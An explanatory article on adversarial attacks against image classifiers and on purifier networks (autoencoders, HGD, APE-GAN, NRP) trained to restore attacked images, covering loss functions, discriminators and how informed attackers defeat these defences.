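# Networks that map adversarial images back to clean ones: how they are trained, what a discriminator adds, and whether they withstand informed attackers

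## What is an adversarial image, and what would it mean to undo one?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier give it the wrong label. The classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. Researchers have proposed many defences. One family leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network in front of it, which turns an altered picture back into something close to the original.

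Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the first adversarial images for deep networks. They made changes too small to notice to photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every one an ostrich. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% right after they added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. Changes computed to fool the classifier, about a sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reproduce the best-known picture in the field, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon with high confidence after a change no viewer can see.

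### How small is "slightly"?

The definition has to limit the size of the change, because otherwise swapping the panda for a real gibbon would count as adversarial. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) count an altered image x′ of a clean image x as adversarial when the classifier's output C(x′) differs from C(x) and the distance between x and x′ stays below a fixed bound. This bound is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε.

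The budget depends on how one measures distance. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may alter every value in the image as long as none changes by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, so a few large changes can produce the same distance as many tiny ones.

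A common L-infinity budget is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this budget an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. Neither L-infinity nor L2 matches human perception well. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change in L2, even though a viewer wouldn't notice it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) write in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such metric perfectly measures what people perceive, and they use the norms because most earlier work did.

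### How attackers compute the change

Engineers train a classifier by computing a loss L, a number that is high when the correct label y scores badly, and adjusting the network's weights in the direction that lowers it. An attacker who has the weights can run the same calculation the other way round: hold the weights still and adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step:

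x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by ε, the largest change the L-infinity limit allows. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

Goodfellow and his colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why such small changes suffice. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their expected effect on the score is zero. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argue that designers build them to behave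 fairly linearly because that makes them easier to train.

One step is crude, because the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss further away. The iterated form of FGSM takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the total change so that it stays within ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, is this procedure from a random starting point inside the budget:

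xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image if a step leaves the budget. For CIFAR-10 they took steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. This conjecture is based on the networks they tried and is not proven, but it is a large part of why PGD became a standard test.

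Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attacker fixes no budget. He picks a wrong label t and searches for the smallest L2 change δ that produces it, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f compares the classifier's raw scores: it is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t, and it stops falling once t is in the lead. (A setting called κ makes the attacker keep going until t leads by a chosen margin.) The constant c sets how much a successful deception is worth relative to a small change, and the attacker finds the lowest c that works by repeated halving. This is slow. In their comparison of variants, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

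How effective a defence appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Defensive distillation, which retrains a classifier on another network's softened outputs, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, therefore means little unless the attack and its budget are also reported.

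### What the attacker knows

The attacker's knowledge also matters. Suppose a defender puts a protective step in front of a classifier. An oblivious attacker does not know about this step and computes the adversarial image using the classifier alone. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier and the type of defence, but not the defence's parameters. A white-box attacker knows every parameter of both.

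Papers do not use these terms consistently. Guo and colleagues call an attack "gray-box" when the attacker has the classifier's architecture and parameters "but is unaware of the defense strategy". Such an attacker is oblivious by the definition just given. Readers who mistake their gray-box results for results against an informed attacker will overrate the defence.

An adaptive attack is designed to target the classifier and its defence together. The term describes how the attacker uses his knowledge, so it does not mean the same as "white-box". An attacker who knows every parameter of the defence could still run plain PGD on the classifier alone, and the result would not measure how well the defence withstands an attack designed to defeat it.

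Keeping a classifier secret protects it only weakly. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images computed against one MNIST network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Some even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. An attacker with no access to a classifier can therefore train a substitute, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target. Carlini and Wagner cite this as a reason to assume from the start that the attacker has full access.

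### Putting the image back

To undo an attack, a defender trains a network G to turn the attacked image x′ into a new image, then passes that image to the unchanged classifier C. The defence works if C(G(x′)) is the correct label of the original x. Together, the two networks form the defended classifier, C(G(x)).

This is a looser demand than recovering x pixel by pixel. Exact recovery is impossible in general, because many possible originals lie within the attack budget of the same attacked image and nothing in that image identifies the true one, so G has to rely on what clean images are usually like. *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the usual geometric account, in which clean images concentrate near a surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrays, an attack moves an image away from that surface, and the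 network moves it back. Getting close to the original is often enough, because classifiers tolerate a good deal of random error, but even a small remaining perturbation can still change the label if it aligns with the classifier's gradient. G must also leave clean images intact, because the defender doesn't know which images have been attacked and has to pass every image through G. Any damage to the clean ones lowers clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that get the right label.

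Networks can certainly learn the opposite mapping, from clean images to adversarial ones. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to do this in a single pass, and on MNIST their most aggressive versions produced the intended wrong label for 89% to 96% of images. "Inverse transformation network" is more a description of a network that maps adversarial images back to clean ones than a fixed name. Researchers also call such a network a "purifier", "denoiser" or "reformer". Ito, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Image Transformation Network for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks and Its Security Evaluation*, instead use the phrase for an attack that uses a network to try to recover plain pictures from visually encrypted ones.

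An inverse network had two obvious alternatives. The first was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacks computed against its own current weights. Mądry and colleagues did this with PGD on CIFAR-10, and their network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, and each training step required a new multi-step attack. The second was to detect attacked images and refuse to classify them, but this leaves the user without a label, and each false alarm rejects a clean image. An inverse network seemed to avoid these problems. It lets the classifier label every image without retraining, and in principle one G can be placed in front of any classifier that takes the same kind of image. Guo and colleagues call such defences model-agnostic and list hand-designed ones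 such as JPEG compression and image rescaling. They also observed in 2017 that nobody had yet shown one to be very effective.

### The first attempt, and what happened to it

The idea is almost as old as the attacks. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried simple remedies on MNIST classifiers. Mild blurring helped, but still left between 43% and 68% of attacked digits misclassified. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Theirs passed a digit's 784 pixel values through layers of 256, 128 and 256 units and output 784 new values. They trained it to map adversarial images to the originals, and to map clean images to themselves so that it would learn to leave them unchanged.

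Against the old attacks, this cut error on attacked test images from about 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7%, close to the classifiers' error on clean digits. An autoencoder trained on attacks against one classifier also helped the others, with 9.2% error in the worst pairing. Even a denoising autoencoder trained only on digits with mild random noise reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%. Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial perturbations have a simple structure that a network can easily learn to remove.

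Then they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one network. Both parts are differentiable, so an attacker can carry the gradient of the loss back through C and then G to the pixels. They used a version of Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change, tuned so that it fooled the network on more than 99% of images. They recorded the average distortion the search needed, which is lower when the network is easier to fool.

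| Classifier (MNIST) | Error on attacked images, bare classifier | Same images, after the autoencoder | Distortion needed to fool the bare classifier | Distortion needed to fool autoencoder plus classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Built on an autoencoder's features | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
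| Convolutional network | 100% | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

In all four cases the defended classifier was easier to fool than the bare one, and the convolutional network, which had the lowest error on clean digits, did worst. (Gu and Rigazio's printed formula for distortion is a mean squared change, without the square root that Szegedy and colleagues take. Their figures are so close to the earlier ones that they probably took the root too, and the ordering is the same either way.) The test covers only small greyscale digits and one kind of attack, so the drop may differ in size on photographs, but the route through G to the pixels does not depend on the dataset.

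Gu and Rigazio's tentative explanation is that the autoencoder learned to reproduce pixels without using information about the classification task, and so added blind spots of its own. They then built the defence into the classifier instead of repairing the autoencoder, using a training penalty that discourages each layer's output from changing quickly when its input changes. Attackers needed 8% to 27% more distortion to fool these classifiers than the undefended ones.

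## How is a network trained to turn an attacked image back into the clean one?

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder learned from matched pairs of attacked and original digits, and many later inverse networks learn the same way. The method is ordinary supervised learning, and it needs no human annotation, because the defender makes the attacked images and already has the originals. It has five steps:

1. Take a trained classifier C and freeze its weights.
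2. Attack each training image x with FGSM, PGD or another method, and store the result x′ together with x.
3. Feed x′ to G, which outputs an image x̂ = G(x′).
4. Measure how far x̂ is from x. The simplest measure is a pixel loss, ‖x̂ − x‖, which adds up the absolute differences between pixel values (L1) or their squares.
5. Adjust G's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 3 with the next pairs.

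The defender computes the attacks once, before training starts, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. This also means that the attacks are computed without regard to G. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Yu (2021) names this as a possible cause of these networks' failures against informed attackers.

### The training pairs

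*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes HGD, a denoiser built to protect the photograph classifier Inception v3. HGD won the defence track of a 2017 competition. Athalye and Carlini (2018) then reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% by attacking the denoiser and classifier as one network, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*).

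Liao and colleagues took 30 photographs from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They attacked each of these 30,000 photographs in seven ways: FGSM against each of three classifiers separately, FGSM against all three at once, and iterated FGSM against all three at once with two, four and eight steps. For each of the resulting 210,000 images, they drew the L-infinity budget at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16 (out of 255), so G received both barely and heavily altered photographs. They trained for 20 to 30 passes through this set. The adversarially trained classifier they used for comparison had needed about 200 passes through all 1.2 million ImageNet training images.

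The attack used to make the training images affects how well the network works. In *DISCO*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) trained an inverse network on pairs of attacked and clean CIFAR-10 images, and varied the attack. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, run at 8/255 against the classifier without the inverse network. Accuracy was 85.6% when the training images came from 100-step PGD, 84.9% with iterated FGSM, and only 77.1% with one-step FGSM. The one-step FGSM version also did worst on clean images.

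### Clean images as inputs

Training on attacked images alone does not directly teach G to leave clean ones intact. Gu and Rigazio also trained their autoencoders to map clean images to themselves, and these autoencoders raised the error on clean digits only slightly. The convolutional network's error rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, and the largest rise among the four classifiers was from 1.8% to 2.1%. They also note that a defender can stack several such autoencoders, presumably because each later one receives an image that is already nearly clean.

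Patrick, Geyer and colleagues wanted the same behaviour in *Reconstructive Training for Real-World Robustness in Image Classification*, but their published algorithm gives the network only attacked photographs as input and uses the clean ones as targets. Their classifier, VGG19, was 72.2% accurate on unattacked photographs. Its accuracy fell to 66.5% when those photographs first passed through a network trained on FGSM images, and to 64.4% with a network trained on PGD images. They attribute part of this loss to the network treating every image as corrupted.

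HGD's training set also consists of attacked images only, yet its best versions lower Inception v3's accuracy on clean photographs by only about half a percentage point. It probably helped that an image attacked at budget 1 is almost clean and that HGD outputs a correction rather than a new picture. These results come from different networks, datasets and attacks, so they do not isolate how much the clean inputs contribute.

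### The whole image or only the noise?

An autoencoder outputs the whole picture, and every detail has to pass through its narrow middle layer. This hardly matters for MNIST digits, but it does for photographs. When Liao and colleagues put a convolutional autoencoder in front of Inception v3, accuracy on clean photographs dropped from 76.7% to 58.3%.

They replaced it with a U-net. Like an autoencoder, a U-net shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. Each enlarging stage also receives the features that the network computed at the same resolution on the way down, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. Theirs outputs an estimate d̂ of the attacker's perturbation, and the defender subtracts this from the input:

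x̂ = x′ − d̂

For a clean image, the correct d̂ is zero everywhere, which is much easier to output than a sharp copy of a photograph. Accuracy on clean photographs was 75.3% with the U-net in place.

However, if G underestimates the perturbation, subtracting its estimate leaves the remainder in the output. Patrick and colleagues were similarly worried that connections bypassing the bottleneck would give the attack more chances to reach the final image. Their network outputs whole images, and they gave it only one such connection, from the first block to the last, to restore visual detail.

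### Lower pixel error, lower accuracy

Liao and colleagues trained both the autoencoder and the U-net with an L1 pixel loss and tested them on photographs that neither had been trained on. Their "white-box" test set contains attacks on Inception v3, alone or together with two other classifiers. They acknowledge in a footnote that these attacks are oblivious. They measured how far each output was from the clean original and how often Inception v3 labelled the outputs correctly.

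| Defence, trained with pixel loss | Pixel error, budget 4 | Accuracy, budget 4 | Pixel error, budget 16 | Accuracy, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

At budget 4, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%, even though its output was twice as far from the original as the attacked image was. The U-net's output was the closest to the original, but it raised accuracy only to 20.0%. At budget 16, accuracy fell slightly even though the U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error.

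The autoencoder's pixel error offers a clue. It was about 0.036 on clean images, at budget 4 and at budget 16 alike, so most of it must be detail lost in the bottleneck and not leftover attack. The U-net's smaller error may well contain more of the attack itself. (This is an inference from the figures. The two networks differ in several ways, and Liao and colleagues did not test the differences one at a time.)

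Their own explanation is what they call error amplification. A deep classifier computes its answer in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. They compared the classifier's response to an altered image x̂ with its response to the clean image x at every layer l:

E = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the list of numbers that layer l outputs for x, and E is the size of the disturbance relative to the normal response. They averaged E over 30 attacked photographs at budget 16, and did the same for photographs with random noise. The U-net greatly reduced the disturbance in the pixels, but what remained grew layer by layer. At the top of the classifier, it was close to the disturbance from the untreated attack and far above that from random noise. The test covered only 30 images and one kind of attack, but the pattern fits the accuracies in the table.

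### A linear illustration

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how a small error can do more harm than a large one. It uses a linear classifier whose score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, plus a constant. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. The classifier labels the image correctly as long as the score is above zero. The clean image scores 2, so its margin is 2.

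An attacker with a budget of 8/255 shifts every pixel value by that amount in the direction that lowers the score. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8, to −2.8. If G removes half the perturbation at every pixel, the score still falls by 2.4, to −0.4, and the label is still wrong. G would have to remove about 59% of the perturbation to restore the label.

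Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, added to the clean image in place of the attack, changes a typical pixel more than the attack did. But the noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so the total typically shifts by only 0.05 × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.14, which is too little to change the label. The average pixel error is about 0.040 for the noise and 0.016 for the half-removed attack, so the image that the classifier gets right has two and a half times the pixel loss. The autoencoder's pixel error at budget 4 exceeded the U-net's by nearly the same factor.

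A pixel loss can easily lead G to undo only part of an attack. Suppose the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8, and G receives a pixel with value 108. In the training pairs, such pixels were originally 100 three times out of four and 116 the fourth time. The output with the lowest expected L1 loss is 100, which removes the perturbation completely at three in four of these pixels and doubles it at the fourth. Over thousands of pixels, the classifier's score recovers half of what it lost to the attack, which is too little in the example above. With a squared loss, the best output is the mean, 104, and the score recovers only a quarter.

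Deep networks are less simple than the toy classifier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is close to linear around an image, and reports markedly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The toy classifier shows why the direction of the remaining error matters, but it has no layers, so it cannot explain why the error grows from one layer to the next.

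### Measuring the error through the classifier

If the harm appears at the top of the classifier, the defender can measure the error there. Liao and colleagues kept the U-net and the training images and changed only the loss. They compared four:

- **Pixel loss:** the L1 distance between x̂ and x.
- **Feature loss:** the L1 distance between the outputs of C's last convolutional layer for x̂ and for x.
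- **Logit loss:** the L1 distance between C's raw scores (logits) for x̂ and for x.
- **Label loss:** the usual classification loss of C on x̂.

For the feature, logit and label losses, the training procedure feeds G's output into the frozen classifier and carries the gradient back through C to G's weights. Only the label loss requires the correct labels. The feature and logit losses use C's response to the clean image as the target, so any collection of unlabelled photographs will do. (Liao and colleagues abbreviate their pixel guided denoiser to PGD, which has nothing to do with the attack of that name.)

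They also made a second test set by attacking Inception v4, a classifier that wasn't used to make the training images. The columns headed "transferred" give Inception v3's accuracy on those images.

| Loss used to train the U-net | Clean images | Oblivious, budget 4 | Oblivious, budget 16 | Transferred, budget 4 | Transferred, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
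| Pixel | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Feature | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Label | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Replacing the pixel loss with the logit loss raised accuracy at budget 4 from 20.0% to 75.2%, within 1.5 points of the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean photographs. The network and the data stayed the same, so the gain must come from the loss. This is consistent with the layer-wise measurements, which showed that with the logit loss, the disturbance at the top of the classifier was close to that of random noise.

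Liao and colleagues consider the differences among the feature, logit and label losses insignificant, and chose the logit loss because it best balanced performance on clean and attacked images. A weakness of the label loss is that G can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation when the attacker used that label to compute the FGSM gradient. Patrick and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images, and with it VGG19 classified 75.2% of FGSM-attacked photographs correctly, compared with 72.2% of clean photographs with no defence. They regard this as a form of overfitting. HGD with the label loss may have a milder form of the same problem, since it scored higher on attacked images at budget 4 than on clean ones. However, it was also trained only on attacked images, which could explain the difference.

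### What the logit loss does to the picture

With the logit loss, HGD's output images were further from the originals in pixel terms than the attacked images were. Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation that G subtracted against the one the attacker had added, and fitted a line through the points. Perfect removal would give a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 for the pixel loss, so that network removed only part of the perturbation. It was above 1 for the logit loss, with a lot of scatter. They conclude that HGD removes adversarial noise and also adds a perturbation of its own that helps the classifier. They call it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

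The toy classifier shows how HGD can reverse an attack's effect on the classifier without restoring the clean image. If G subtracted twice the perturbation at half of the pixels and left the rest unchanged, the score would return to exactly 2, so a logit loss would be zero. Every pixel would still be as far from its original value as before.

If people also need to look at the images, the defender can combine the label loss with a pixel loss. Patrick and colleagues first trained their network to reconstruct images visually, then added the label loss while keeping a pixel term based on root mean squared error and a standard measure of picture quality. They call the frozen classifier a "discriminator", but unlike the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), it never learns to tell clean images from G's outputs.

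### Is a pixel loss always the wrong choice?

A loss measured through the classifier also worked better in a study of random noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) placed a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier, added Gaussian noise to many copies of each image and took a majority vote over the resulting labels. For some images, one can prove that no change below a certain L2 size alters the voted label. That size depends on how reliably the classifier labels the denoised copies. The paper compared a squared pixel loss with a loss that is low when the classifier gives the denoised copy the same label as the clean image. On CIFAR-10, with full access to the classifier, the label-matching loss gave higher guaranteed accuracy than either the pixel loss or pixel training followed by label-matching. Because the noise was not aimed at the classifier, the weakness of the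 pixel loss does not depend on an adversary. The loss measures pixel differences, while the defender wants to preserve the label.

Later work has also used HGD's feature loss. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) describes a U-net denoiser whose training loss uses the frozen classifier's last convolutional features, but this denoiser takes attacked images that the defender has scrambled with a secret key.

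Yet Ho and Vasconcelos got their 85.6% on CIFAR-10 with only an L1 pixel loss. The same method kept 68.2% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs, against 72.6% on clean ones, so the small size of CIFAR-10 images doesn't explain the result. These were oblivious attacks too. Their network differs from HGD's U-net in how it builds the output. It computes 64 features for each pixel of the attacked image, and a second, smaller network then predicts that pixel's colour from the features in the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around it. It trains on patches, 48 × 48 pixels for ImageNet, so it never has to model a whole photograph. Ho and Vasconcelos argue that patches are enough because an imperceptible attack doesn't change the picture's overall structure.

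Their network predicts a new colour for each pixel, whereas HGD's subtracts a correction from the attacked image, and this may also matter. The two experiments used different attacks and budgets, so they do not establish which difference is responsible. However, they show that Liao and colleagues' result is specific to a particular network and training set. That result is good evidence that a low pixel error does not guarantee a correct label, but weaker evidence that pixel losses cannot work.

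Pixel losses can also blur the output. When several originals could have produced the same attacked image, G minimizes a squared loss by outputting their average, which is blurry even if each original is sharp. *RemedyGS* (2025), which describes a purifier for photographs used to build a 3D scene, reports this over-smoothing. Its training objective keeps the squared pixel loss and adds a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features a trained network computes from them, and a loss from a discriminator.

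## What does a discriminator add to the training?

A pixel loss compares each output with one particular original and can blur the result. A discriminator, also called a critic, is a second network that learns to tell clean images from G's outputs. G's training loss then includes a penalty for outputs that the discriminator can distinguish from clean images.

The idea of training with a discriminator comes from the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to produce new pictures from random numbers. In a purifier, the generator G receives an attacked image instead of random numbers. The defender uses the discriminator only during training, then puts G alone in front of the classifier.

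### The two-player game

The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a clean one. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Generative Adversarial Networks* explains, D first computes an unrestricted score o and then converts it with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵒ). The two networks compete over a single quantity:

V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x′)))]

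The first average, E, is over clean images x, and the second is over attacked images x′. Training adjusts D's weights to raise V, which is high when D gives clean images scores near 1 and G's outputs scores near 0. It adjusts G's weights to lower V, though G can affect only the second term. Purdue University's teaching code for these networks updates D and then G on each batch of images.

The best possible D has a simple form. Let p(x) be the frequency of an image x among clean images, and q(x) its frequency among G's outputs. The value that D assigns to x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. The slope of this expression is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero at

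D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every image is either sharp or blurred. Among clean images, 90% are sharp and 10% are blurred, while among G's outputs, 40% are sharp and 60% are blurred. The best discriminator, D*, outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69, for a sharp image and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14, for a blurred one. G can therefore lower V by producing more sharp images. Once 90% of its outputs are sharp, D* is 0.5 for both and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

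Putting D* back into V shows what G minimises against an ideal discriminator:

V(G, D*) = −log 4 + 2 · JS(p, q)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. In the example it starts at about 0.15. G reaches the lowest possible V, −log 4, only when its outputs have the same distribution as clean images.

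Real training only approximates this. D has limited capacity and has usually had little time to adapt to G's latest changes. D is also a neural network, so a small perturbation can mislead it, and G may raise the score D gives an image without making the image any cleaner.

Engineers also tend to train G to minimise −log D instead of log(1 − D), which gives G a larger gradient early in training. At that stage D easily distinguishes G's outputs from clean images and might give one a score of 0.01. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the raw score o, before the sigmoid, is −D, or −0.01 here, so G's weights barely change. The slope of −log D is −(1 − D), or −0.99. Both losses train G to raise the score, but in this example the second slope is 99 times as steep.

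### Critics that do not output a probability

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the weakness that it stays constant as G's outputs get closer to clean images, until the two distributions overlap. If a certain pixel is always 100 in clean images and always 104 in G's outputs, an ideal discriminator separates the two perfectly, and the divergence is log 2. If G improves and outputs 101, the divergence is still log 2.

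A Wasserstein critic, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses this. It returns an unrestricted score f(x) instead of a probability, and its training maximises the gap between the average scores of the two groups:

E[f(x)] − E[f(G(x′))]

Scaling up all the critic's scores could widen this gap without limit, so the method limits how steep f can be by requiring that moving an image by a distance of 1 change its score by at most 1. The largest possible gap then equals the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the outputs would have to move to match the distribution of clean images. In the pixel example, this distance falls from 4 to 1 as G improves. In practice, engineers enforce the steepness limit only approximately, often by penalising large gradients in the critic.

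A relativistic critic also gives each image an unrestricted score C, but its training depends on the difference between the scores of clean images and outputs. G minimises

−log σ(C(G(x′)) − C(x))

where σ is the sigmoid function. If a clean image and an output both score 2, an ordinary discriminator gives each a probability of 0.88, and G's loss −log D is only 0.13. The relativistic loss is 0.69, because the output does not yet score higher than the clean image. G therefore still has a substantial gradient to learn from. The "average" version of this critic compares each score with the average score of the other group in the batch.

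### APE-GAN

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained a purifier, *APE-GAN* ("adversarial perturbation elimination with GAN"), using a discriminator that outputs a probability. Their G is a plain chain of convolutional layers. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, two layers each halve the image's width and height, and two more restore them. The ImageNet version has three of each. D has three or four convolutional layers that also shrink the image, followed by one or two ordinary layers that reduce the result to a single probability.

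Shen and colleagues trained G on images they had attacked with FGSM. The clean originals are both the targets of the pixel loss and the discriminator's examples of real images. The table gives the set-up for each dataset, with attack budgets on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Dataset | Training images | FGSM budget | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full training set | 0.3 | 64 | 2 |
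| CIFAR-10 | Full training set | 0.1 | 64 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Random sample of 50,000 | 8/255 | 16 | 30 |

The CIFAR-10 budget is about three times the common 8/255, so a viewer could see many of these changes.

G minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

0.7 × pixel loss + 0.3 × adversarial loss

The pixel loss is the mean squared difference between G's output and the clean original, and the adversarial loss is 1 − log D(G(x′)), where the constant 1 has no effect on training. The weights, 0.7 for the pixel loss and 0.3 for the adversarial loss, don't show which loss dominates, because the two have different scales. A typical pixel error of 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01, which the weight reduces to 0.007. Leaving out the constant, an output that D scores at 0.5 adds 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21, which is thirty times as much. This doesn't prove that the adversarial loss dominates, because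 training depends on the slopes of the losses, not their sizes.

Shen and colleagues update G twice for each update of D to keep D's loss from falling to zero. They found that D often learns much faster than G, because telling two sets of images apart is easier than producing a convincing image. Once D separates the two sets perfectly, its scores are usually little help in telling which outputs are closer to clean.

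The paper contains a contradiction about how D learns. Its statement of the overall game has D raise log D(x) for clean images and lower log D(G(x′)) for outputs, as one would expect. But the loss it prints for the discriminator is

−Σ [log D(x) + log D(G(x′))]

Minimising this would push D towards 1 on clean images and on outputs alike. A network that returned 1 for everything would reach the minimum, and G would learn nothing from it. The standard loss is

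−Σ [log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(x′)))]

The printed version is probably a misprint, because Shen and colleagues describe D throughout as a network that separates clean images from reconstructed ones.

Accounts differ on whether G was trained on clean images as well as attacked ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), who broke APE-GAN with an informed attack, write in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that its designers trained G to project both normal and attacked images onto the set of clean ones. A few lines later, they mention only FGSM images. Shen and colleagues' own formulas and training details include only attacked inputs, so G apparently was never trained to leave clean images unchanged. Even so, placing G in front of a classifier raised the error on clean images by at most 1.1 percentage points on the three datasets.

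Unlike HGD's logit loss, neither of APE-GAN's losses uses the classifier. Shen and colleagues present this as an advantage because one G can then protect classifiers whose weights the defender doesn't have. The defender still needs some classifier's gradients to make the FGSM images.

APE-GAN recovered much of the lost accuracy under oblivious attacks, but it's hard to know how much of this was due to the discriminator, because Shen and colleagues don't report results for the same generator trained with the pixel loss alone. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders and Ho and Vasconcelos's network also did well against oblivious attacks, and neither used a discriminator.

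### NRP

In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Naseer, Khan and colleagues train their neural representation purifier (NRP) with both a critic and a feature loss. They wanted one network that could protect classifiers, object detectors and systems that outline the objects in a picture. These tasks use different kinds of labels, so the team designed a way to make attacked images without labels.

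Their attack uses VGG, an ImageNet classifier, with its weights frozen. It works like PGD, but instead of the classification loss, it increases the mean absolute difference between one VGG layer's features for the clean image x and the altered image x′. Without the random starting point, x′ would initially equal x, so the two sets of features would be identical and the attack would have no initial direction.

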